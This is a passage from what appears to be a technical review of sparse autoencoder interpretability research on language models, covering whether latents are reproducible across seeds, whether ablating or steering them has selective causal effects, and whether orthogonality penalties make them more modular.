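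A large dictionary has too many combinations of latents to check, so Nelson and colleagues require the property only for the combined set of latents active on any two inputs in the data. They prove that if two SAEs meet this approximate condition and reconstruct varied enough data well, their dictionaries and codes must be nearly the same, apart from order and sign. When they later formalised the proof for a computer proof checker, they found that one assumption was too weak and corrected it.

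They also built SAEs meant to come closer to meeting the condition. One change allows negative activations, so a single latent can cover two opposite directions. Another adds a penalty for violating the approximate condition, and they call this version iSAE. A third replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows how well SAEs with different seeds agreed on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. Overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

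| Version | Overlap of active latents | Mean decoder cosine | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| With negative activations | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| iSAE with five-step encoder | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents agree, and 0.63 means about 31. Almost half of the active latents differ for TopK, even though its mean cosine is 0.81. The improvement came from allowing negative activations. Adding the penalty lowered the overlap on Pythia but raised it from 0.52 to 0.59 on the image model DINOv2. No version was both more stable and more accurate than TopK on Pythia. On artificial data, the version with the five-step encoder reached an overlap of 0.997, so the theory works where its assumptions hold. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap on real activations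 is mostly an optimisation problem.

### Repeatable latents need not be concepts

Nelson and colleagues call this kind of identifiability a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs. A method can meet this requirement and still find the wrong things. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same answer every time apart from signs, but nobody expects each component to be a concept. An SAE's biases can be just as repeatable. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so a latent for "starts with S, except for 'short'" could turn up in every run. Allowing negative activations may improve stability by putting two unrelated concepts on opposite ends of one latent. In these cases, agreement between runs would not show that the model's later layers use the latent as a unit.

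Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are wrong, either. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, the artificial data had 80 true directions and the SAEs had 160 latents. The learned directions had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true ones, but only 0.77 with those from other runs. Because there were more latents than true directions, each run could represent the same directions differently. This is a reason for caution about Nelson and colleagues' argument that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, the two mechanisms cannot both be correct. Two sets of latents can be different descriptions of the same mechanism, for example when one SAE has a single latent for punctuation and another has several for particular marks.

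### Do matching latents have the same effect?

For causal claims, it matters more whether two matched latents have the same effect on the model's output than whether they point in the same direction. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) ablated latents in two image models and then, separately, their matches in an SAE trained with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions, so a pass is good evidence that a latent has a real counterpart in the other SAE.

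Part of the explanation lies in the layer where the ablation takes place. The squared difference between what the two latents add there, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their activation sizes. Li found that a pair almost always passed the output test if this quantity was at most 0.25 and failed otherwise. On the first set of test images, at most 1.3% of predictions made this way were wrong. Suppose two latents have c = 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, and fire in perfect proportion, so that ρ = 1. Even with the most favourable r, which is also 0.7, the quantity is 0.51, above the 0.25 cutoff. A latent can therefore count as "recovered" in most of the seed studies even though ablating its counterpart would have a clearly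 different effect.

SAE families differ in design, data and training recipe, which raises the same question. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using latents that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". These latents are the easiest to match across families because each is tied to a word. The team ablated them at every layer in seven model and SAE family pairings, 208 layers in all. In 178 of these layers, this lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating comparable latents did.

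The team chose latents whose decoder directions resemble the word's embedding, the vector the model first uses to represent it, so some drop was to be expected. But the effect was still significant in eight of the nine layers where they compared these latents with others that resembled an embedding equally closely. This is good evidence that such latents usually contribute to the score for their word.

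It is less clear how much the model depends on any one latent. Cho and colleagues also ranked all words by the score the activation at the ablated layer would give them. They counted a latent as replaceable if ablating it no more than doubled its word's rank number, for example from 10th to 20th place. By this measure, 96% to 98% of latents were replaceable in LlamaScope, a family of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 62% to 71% were in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In LlamaScope, other latents apparently supply most of the same information, so ablating one removes little of the concept.

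That comparison can't separate the effect of the SAEs from that of the models, because the team tested LlamaScope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. Gemma 3 1B allows the fairest comparison, because the team had two SAE families for it. With Gemma Scope, 91% of the latents were replaceable and the drop in the word's score was significant in 9 of 26 layers. With BatchTopK SAEs, 68% were replaceable and the drop was significant in 18 of 25. The language model was the same, but the two families also differ in size and training data, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. A researcher who used only Gemma Scope could conclude that Gemma 3 1B hardly depends on single-word latents, and one who used only the BatchTopK SAEs could conclude that it often does.

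## Does changing one latent change only one concept?

The experiments on single-word latents measured how ablating a latent changed the score of its own word. Testing selectivity also requires measuring concepts the latent is not supposed to affect. Mueller and colleagues did this for four concepts at once. Most of the latents they examined tracked a single concept. Steering with two latents together had almost exactly the same effect as adding their separate effects, but steering with one latent usually changed several concepts.

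### Four labelled concepts

The team generated sentences from a grammar, so each had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "Unsuccessfully, the malevolent dragon damaged the corrupted land" is active, past, negative and fantasy. The training set had 382,459 sentences. By oversampling positive sentences about science, the team could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from 0 to 1 before training an SAE.

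They trained several designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, including ReLU and TopK SAEs and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences. They then computed the disentanglement of each latent and the completeness of each concept:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's predictive importance that goes to concept j, and Qᵢⱼ is the share of concept j's prediction that comes from latent i. The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for D and the number of latents for C, which keeps both scores between 0 and 1. With four concepts, if 90% of a latent's importance goes to tense and 10% to sentiment, its disentanglement is 0.77.

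Disentanglement was high for every SAE design, and completeness was low. Completeness is hard to translate into a number of latents because it depends on the size of the dictionary. For example, a concept shared equally by ten of 16,384 latents would still have a completeness of 0.76. The team therefore also trained probes that could use only a limited number of latents. For most designs, the probes improved little beyond about ten latents per concept, but with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50.

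The ReLU SAEs are unrepresentative of those researchers normally use, because they were barely sparse. About half of their latents were active at a time, versus less than 1% in the public SAEs used for comparison.

Mueller and colleagues predicted from these scores that steering would be selective. They expected that if steering failed, it would be because about nine other latents also encoded the concept, so changing one would have too little effect.

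### Steering one latent at a time

For each value of a concept, such as "past" or "science", the team found the latent whose activation correlated best with it and set that latent to five times its largest activation. Probes at the model's final layer gave a score for every value before and after. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the score of value j when steering with the latent for value i. Then

selectivity of latent i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

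independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

Both sums cover only the values of the other three concepts. Selectivity compares a latent's intended effect with its side effects, while independence compares the effect of a value's own latent on that value with the effects of all the other latents on it. Both measures are ratios, so they can exceed 1. Suppose the latent for "past" raises the score for "past" by 2, raises "positive" and "science" by 0.5 each, lowers "passive" by 1 and changes nothing else. Its side effects add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, as much as its intended effect, so its selectivity is 2/2 = 1.

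These are the average scores, with SAEs trained on text in which positive sentiment and science had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9:

| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
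| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A latent that moved every value equally would have a selectivity of 0.11 to 0.14, because the sum covers seven to nine other values. All the averages are well above that, so the latents favour their own concepts. But at a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to 3.4 times the intended effect, so each other value moves on average about 40% to 50% as much as the intended one. At 0.84, the best average in the table, each moves about 13% to 17% as much. In ten of the 12 combinations of SAE, correlation and model, even the most selective latent scored below 1.

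The scores are somewhat harsh because a shift in tense counts twice, once for "past" and once for "present". Adding more concepts to the sum would also lower the scores, so they are useful for comparing SAEs within this study but not across studies.

One of the team's examples shows a possible side effect of steering. Without steering, Gemma continued "Once upon a time," with a story about buying a box of pencils. After the team raised a latent for science, it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. The second story is closer to science, but it is also sadder.

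Raising the correlation in the SAE's training text from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently lower selectivity, so correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects. Interactions between latents don't explain them either. Adding the changes from steering with each of two latents separately predicted the change from steering with both at once, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. This held for the "science" and "positive" scores at steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the largest activation.

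This agreement is almost guaranteed for the SSAEs. They were trained on the final layer, which the linear probes also use, so little or nothing in between could make the effects interact. The result is more informative for the ReLU and TopK SAEs, which were trained on the middle layer. Even there, an R² over a fiftyfold range of strengths mostly reflects the large effects and could hide small interactions.

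The study's main limitation is that it covers only four concepts and uses sentences from one grammar. It is good evidence that a latent can look disentangled and still steer badly, but weak evidence about how often this happens in ordinary text.

### Orthogonal directions with shared effects

Latents can have additive effects and still be poorly selective. For example, two latents could have orthogonal decoder directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), while later layers measure concept A by the dot product of the activation with (1, 0.6) and concept B by its dot product with (0.5, 1).

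| Intervention | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first latent by 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raise the second latent by 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Raise both by 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Changing both latents together changes each concept by exactly the sum of the separate effects, because dot products distribute over addition. The latents are therefore modular, but each one changes both concepts.

The first latent has a selectivity of 1/0.5 = 2 here only because there is one other concept to affect. If there were seven other concepts, and later layers gave the first coordinate a weight of 0.5 for each, its selectivity would be 1/3.5, or 0.29, which is the average for the ReLU SAEs on Pythia at the lower correlation.

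The later layers set the weight of 0.5. If they measured B along (0, 1) instead, the first latent would no longer affect B, even if the decoder directions, activations and labels all stayed the same. Training an SAE to have more orthogonal decoder directions would not help in this example, because these directions are already orthogonal.

One can still change A alone by raising the first latent by 1 and lowering the second by 0.5, which raises A by 0.7 and leaves B unchanged. When effects are additive, one can calculate such combinations from measurements of how each latent affects each concept. But concepts that no one has measured may also change.

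### Editing one fact about a city

Setting a latent to five times its largest activation can produce activations unlike any the model normally processes, which may cause some of the side effects. The editing test with Paris and Tokyo instead uses values that occur naturally in another prompt. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type.

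On Llama 2 7B, SAE latents scored 48.6% on held-out cities and other entities. Replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%. The best method, which learns a subspace from examples of edits that did and did not change the right attributes, scored 60.1%. An edit that changes nothing would score 50%, so the SAE's successes on target attributes did not make up for its damage to the others. But the comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage, because its latents were chosen by how well they predicted an attribute, while the best method learned directly from interventions. Errors in the SAE's reconstruction could also affect its edits.

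*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of this test that learns which latents to swap, which gives SAEs a better chance of scoring well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this version and reported a score of 0.706 for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Repeating the test with other random seeds hardly changed the score.

That score is clearly better than doing nothing, but it is for a large group of latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to select latents for the country of a city. It chose 12,900 of 65,536 latents in a ReLU SAE and 2,828 in a TopK SAE. Many of these may do nothing, since 5,185 of the 12,900 had too few measurable effects for the team to analyse.

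Other benchmarks that try to measure selectivity have worse problems. The targeted probe perturbation test in *SAEBench* ablates the latents whose removal most damages a probe for one class, such as a profession, and compares that damage with the damage to probes for other classes. Chanin found that when the test ablated 500 latents, SAEs scored worse the longer they had trained. Researchers can't check RAVEL against artificial data with known directions, because it needs a real language model to edit. Its results also call for caution because Korznikov and colleagues found similar scores for trained and partly random SAEs.

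Some side effects may come from the language model itself and appear with any editing method. None of the five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tested could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though they could separate language from continent. One explanation is that the model stores the entangled attributes together. Another is that it computes the language from the country, in which case changing the country would normally change the language too, and this shouldn't count against the latent. This second explanation is less plausible for the four-concept study, because changing a sentence to the past tense doesn't imply that it should become more scientific or more positive.

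The choice of layer matters too. With the best supervised method, the score for preserving other attributes while editing a city's country rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A latent's selectivity therefore depends partly on how much processing the model has done before the intervention.

### The same latent in different contexts

A latent could also have different side effects in different prompts. Hoang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B by ablating one layer 12 latent at a time, in up to 64 prompts where it was active, and recording how every vocabulary token's score changed. If a latent works as a fixed steering direction, these changes should point the same way in every prompt, though their size may vary. The team counted a latent as having one shared effect direction if the changes from different prompts had an average pairwise cosine of at least 0.80.

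The researchers distinguished two kinds of latent. Value-like latents are tied to stable information, such as the country a city is in, and the researchers took these from RAVEL. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. They identified these by their regular activity across four tasks, including copying and translation.

| Latents | Number tested | One shared direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
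|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Pointer-like, all three designs | 239 | 3 | 3 |

The last row counts some latents more than once because they were active in several tasks. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like latents had a single effect direction, but 14% to 36% had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Such patterns were much rarer among pointer-like latents.

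Pointer-like latents can be important even without a fixed direction. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt had attached to certain words. Ablating nine latents of the TopK SAE together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating similarly active sets of nine left it at 94% on average. The effects of these latents vary because the answers vary, and copying "apple" requires raising the score of a different token from copying "car". Such a latent could be a causal part of copying without standing for any concept in the output, so a better test would be whether it raises the score of the right word in each prompt.

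For value-like latents, the test is stricter than it needs to be for many practical purposes. Suppose that removing a latent always lowers the score of "France" by 1 and raises the score of one unrelated token by 1, but the unrelated token is different in each prompt. The cosine between any two of these effects is 0.5, so the latent would fail the test even though its effect on "France" is always the same. The result suggests that side effects measured in a few prompts are a poor guide to the side effects in others, but it doesn't show that latents affect their intended words unreliably.

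This seems to conflict with the near-perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found, but additivity for four concepts is weak evidence that a latent's effects don't depend on the prompt. If all effects added up, removing a latent would change the scores in the same direction in every prompt, whichever other latents were active. The additivity test covered only selected pairs of latents and the scores for two values, in sentences from a single grammar, while Hoang and colleagues tracked the whole vocabulary across prompts that gave the later layers different inputs.

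Most of the latents in the table fitted none of the patterns that Hoang and colleagues looked for, and the team draws no conclusions about them. The study also covers only one layer of one model. Because the team measured effects on the final output, they can't tell at which layer a latent's effects begin to diverge.

### Latents that never fire

A latent can point almost exactly along a concept's direction and still never respond to the concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows this with a toy network whose true directions are known. The network compresses 32 inputs into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, matched each of the 22 inputs to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and then ablated that latent on examples where only the matching input was present.

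In a good SAE, with four latents active at a time, two of the 22 matched latents were causally inert. Ablating them changed nothing because they never fired for their inputs. In a deliberately degraded SAE, with 13 active at a time, 17 of the 22 were inert. According to the paper's abstract, these 17 had passed the usual test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90, but only one of them had. Bal retrained both SAEs with reproducible settings. The good SAE again had two inert latents out of 22, while 18 of the degraded SAE's latents passed the test and three of those were inert. Three of 18 is therefore the more reliable figure for the degraded SAE.

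Both of these matches had an absolute cosine above 0.999. The toy network had stored some pairs of inputs in opposite directions, as networks in superposition often do. The SAE had a latent that pointed in one of these directions, and Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so the latent counted as a match for both inputs. But a latent in a TopK SAE of this kind can't have a negative activation, so it fired only for the input it pointed towards.

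When Bal instead steered one of these latents by forcing it to a negative value, the input at the other end of the line rose by 310 times the average change in the other inputs. The decoder direction therefore had a strong and selective effect, although ablating the latent had none. Detection and steering need separate tests, because a latent can fire when the concept is present without having the expected effect when its value changes, and vice versa. Taking the sign into account when matching would have exposed the problem in both cases.

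Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. Even with the required cosine lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of the seven was inert. For the median match, ablation changed the scores of the concept's own words only 1.6 times as much as the scores of other concepts' words. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Seven matches are too few to establish how common inert latents are in real models, and the toy results come from one random seed per SAE.

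### Choosing latents by their effects

Mueller and colleagues chose latents by how well their activations tracked a concept in the input. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), the most optimistic response to such results, argues that this is the wrong way to choose a latent for steering. It distinguishes input latents, which detect something in the text, from output latents, which make the model produce something.

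To measure the difference, they first compare a latent's decoder direction with the model's unembedding vectors and list the 20 tokens it should promote most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they raise the latent by ten times the largest activation on the prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. With r for its rank, p for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary, they compute

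(1 − r/V) × p

before and after the intervention, and the output score is the increase. It takes one run of the model and no labelled examples.

One latent at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Raising it moderately had no clear effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

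The team scored 100 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Few latents scored high on both. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens per steered text, from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Part of this increase comes from the method itself, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

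AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly, provides a more independent test. Its score combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the user's instructions. These are the results for the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
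| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting the model instead | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the original report. Relative to their own unfiltered results, which are a fairer baseline, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from different instructions or from the language model that graded the texts. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, so the scores are higher partly because the method covers fewer concepts. The improvement is still substantial, and it shows that a poor choice of latent explains some of the failures of SAE steering.

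The study covers only the Gemma 2 models and steers with one latent at a time. Steering with a group may work better when a concept is spread over several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that selecting the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents similar to a probe's direction for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests also selecting the other latents that share a split concept.

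A latent that reliably produces its concept may still change others. AxBench's fluency and instruction scores would reflect some general damage, but not a shift in tense or sentiment. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with latents chosen by gradients, a method that favours latents with a large effect on the target's score. These latents had much larger effects but were slightly less selective.

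## Does forcing latents to be orthogonal make them modular?

Choosing latents carefully can't help if the SAE has no latent that changes only the target concept. Some researchers therefore change how the SAE is trained, often by penalising decoder directions that are too similar.

Forcing latents to be orthogonal should reduce interference. If later layers detect each latent by a dot product with its decoder direction, raising one latent by 20 changes the dot product for any other by 20 times the cosine between their directions. At a cosine of 0.35 the change is 7, at 0.11 it is 2.2, and at zero there is none. Orthogonality should also discourage absorption and merging, because both can produce similar directions. A latent that mixes "short" and "starts with S" equally has a cosine of 0.71 with the S latent. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*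 (2025) credits Till with the argument that, because there are infinitely many ways to decompose an activation, an SAE whose directions are far from orthogonal may miss the model's real ones.

### Pushing directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, added such a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents. At each training step, they divide the latents at random into eight groups and find each latent's most similar neighbour in its group. The penalty is

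mean over i of (maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²

where j runs over the other latents in i's group. Grouping cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of eight. Negative cosines escape the penalty, so two latents can still point in opposite directions, and raising one would then lower the reading of the other. Applying the penalty at every fifth step added 4% to 11% to the training time, compared with 15% for a Matryoshka SAE.

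These are the results at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 latents active per token on average:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the nearest other direction | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Variance explained | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Share of the directions' variance that a meta-SAE explains | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
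| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |

The last row comes from a test that ablates latents to stop, for example, a profession classifier from relying on gender. Higher scores are better. The three designs ranked in the same order on every measure in Llama 3 8B. At layer 12 of Gemma, the paper's main setting, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and the meta-SAE's score by 15%.

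The drop in absorption is an improvement, and variance explained fell by less than one percentage point. But Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption much further, even though their directions were slightly less orthogonal, so orthogonality is not the most important factor.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence. Korznikov and colleagues follow Leask and colleagues in counting a direction as more atomic if the meta-SAE can't rebuild it well. Directions that are far apart share few parts, so the penalty makes them harder to rebuild almost by definition, and random directions would be harder still. The paper's count of new latents has the same problem. About 9% of OrtSAE's latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE latent. A random direction would pass this test too, since its closest match among 65,536 others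 would typically have a cosine of about 0.09.

Some individual changes do look like improvements. One BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE directions, one for that word and one for royal titles in general.

The three designs scored about the same on RAVEL, the most direct test of selectivity in the study. Reducing the cosines by almost two thirds did not improve the score. But RAVEL edits many latents at once, so it could miss an improvement in single latents.

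### A bound on interference

Miller and colleagues give a mathematical argument for near-orthogonality. In their causal graph, a list of latent values, Z, determines an ideal output, Y. The same list determines the activation, X, which in turn determines the model's actual output, Ŷ. The activation is a sum of decoder directions of length 1, and the model recovers each latent by a dot product with its decoder direction:

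X = DZ

Ẑ = DᵀX = GZ, where G = DᵀD

G has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between latents everywhere else, so each recovered value contains a little of the other latents unless those cosines are zero. A matrix A converts latent values into scores for the possible outputs. The ideal output uses the scores AZ, and the model's output uses AGZ.

Now raise latent j by δ. The two sets of scores differ by

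A(G − I)(Z + δeⱼ)

where I is the identity matrix and eⱼ is 1 for latent j and 0 for the rest. Part of this difference existed before the intervention. The intervention adds δ times the cosines between latent j and all the other latents, passed through A. Converting scores to probabilities at least halves the length of the difference. Averaged over all d latents, the expected squared gap between the ideal and actual outputs is therefore at most

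½‖A‖² (E‖(G − I)Z‖² + δ²(d − 1)μ)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, and μ is the mean squared cosine over all pairs of latents. In a small simulation with 12 latents in eight dimensions, dictionaries with a lower μ did have smaller gaps.

An orthogonality penalty can't lower the bound much below its value for random directions, because a real SAE's dictionary can't be much more orthogonal than a random one. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, (d − 1)μ is at least 27.4, and random directions give 28.4. The theorem therefore supports making a trained dictionary about as orthogonal as a random one, but gives little reason to go further.

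The bound is also loose. The squared gap between two sets of probabilities never exceeds 2, so the bound is informative only if δ‖A‖ is below about 0.4. The theorem may also overestimate the effect of interference in real networks, because units such as ReLUs output zero below a threshold and so can filter out small amounts of it.

### What the bound leaves open

The theorem assumes that the model reads each latent along its decoder direction, but later layers may read it along a different one. If they read latent i along rᵢ, raising latent j by δ changes the reading by δ(rᵢ · dⱼ), which does not depend on the cosine between dᵢ and dⱼ.

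Making the decoder directions orthogonal can then create interference. In the first section's example, tense and sentiment had the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and reading along (1, −0.75) picked up only tense. If a penalty turned the sentiment direction to (0, 1), the two directions would be orthogonal, but raising the sentiment latent by 1 would lower the tense reading by 0.75.

Using a different inner product doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) requires the directions to be nearly orthogonal under an inner product based on (DDᵀ)⁻¹, and attributes this near-orthogonality to sparsity. But if all the directions have the same length under this inner product, their root-mean-square cosine is the smallest possible for a dictionary of that size, whatever the latents mean.

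Even if the model does read along the decoder directions, low interference doesn't establish that each latent stands for one concept, because the theorem only compares the model's output with an ideal output that may have side effects of its own. In the earlier example of two orthogonal latents that each changed two concepts, G is the identity matrix, so the gap between ideal and actual output is zero. Raising the first latent by 1 still raises the second concept by 0.5, but the ideal output includes the same change because 0.5 is an entry of A. The unselective latents that Mueller and colleagues found are compatible with a gap of zero for the same reason.

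### Swapping names in maths problems

Miller and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B. They took a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents for layer 13 and trained it further on maths problems, with 20 latents active per token. The loss included λ times the sum of squared dot products between decoder directions, computed on 1,024 randomly drawn latents at each step. They trained four versions, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

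They then froze each decoder and inserted the SAE into the language model, so that all information had to pass through it. Finally, they fine-tuned the model's attention weights and the rest of the SAE on the same problems. A stronger penalty made the directions more orthogonal, and accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems did not differ significantly between versions.

For the intervention, the team found 12 latents that each stood for a male first name and chose 30 problems about a man or boy. In every problem, they replaced each name with each of the other 11, for a total of 3,960 cases. In each case, they set the old name's latent to zero and the new name's to 200 wherever the name appeared.

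With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in every version, and answer accuracy was about the same. On the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, a stronger penalty also made the new name appear more often.

Two further measures compared the solutions before and after the swap. The first was the length of the longest sequence of tokens that both solutions contained in the same order, as a share of the original solution's length. The second was a divergence between the mixes of active latents before and after the swap.

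| Penalty λ | Text in common | Change in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did best on both measures, but the two weaker ones did worse than no penalty at all. The team trained only one SAE per penalty, and their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs. The gain in shared text from the strongest penalty (0.010) is smaller than the loss from the penalty below it (0.033), so the gain could be due to chance. Results for other concepts were also mixed. When the team swapped animals, the strongest penalty raised the shared text from 0.761 to 0.819. When they swapped locations, the same penalty left the shared text unchanged but reduced the change in active latents from 0.236 to 0.182.

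The increase in successful name swaps is harder to dismiss, because it grew steadily with the penalty and appeared in both models. But a successful swap shows only that the intended change happened, not that other concepts stayed the same. The stable accuracy is weak evidence of selectivity, since the name in a maths problem doesn't affect the answer. The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the SAE used about two thirds as many latents with the strongest penalty as without it, so the smaller number of latents could also have contributed.

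The fine-tuning also limits what the experiment shows about the original Gemma. All four versions were fine-tuned, so the comparison between penalties is fair, but their later layers may have learned to read along the new decoder directions. That would make the theorem's assumption more accurate for the fine-tuned models than for the original. The experiment is therefore evidence that one can train a model to be easier to edit through its latents, but not that the original model was modular or that an orthogonal SAE would describe it better.

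### Orthogonality without a penalty

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, left the language model unchanged and trained the SAE to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, this SAE needed about 28 active latents per token, while an ordinary SAE that harmed the model's predictions by the same amount needed 69. Its directions were also more orthogonal, with an average cosine to the nearest neighbour 0.17 lower than in the ordinary SAE, although the loss had no term for orthogonality. This supports a link between orthogonality and function, because some of the closely spaced directions in ordinary SAEs apparently help with reconstruction but have little effect on the output.

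However, training again with another seed produced quite different latents. The reconstructed activations also changed the activations in later layers, so the model may have been computing the same output in a different way. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a version that also had to match the activations in later layers. Its latents were similar across seeds, and it needed only 37 per token, but its average nearest-neighbour cosine was just 0.04 lower than the ordinary SAE's. The most orthogonal of the three SAEs was the least reproducible.

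### Concepts that may need to overlap

A penalty on every pair of directions assumes that no two concepts should overlap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, argue that this is wrong for concepts that form a hierarchy. Building on the geometry that Park and colleagues described, they define a dictionary as conditionally orthogonal if

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are at different levels of the hierarchy

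Directions at the same level may overlap. For example, the directions for corgis and greyhounds can be similar, but the direction for "dog" should be orthogonal to the one that distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

Their SAE finds its code by matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It picks the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the direction just used.

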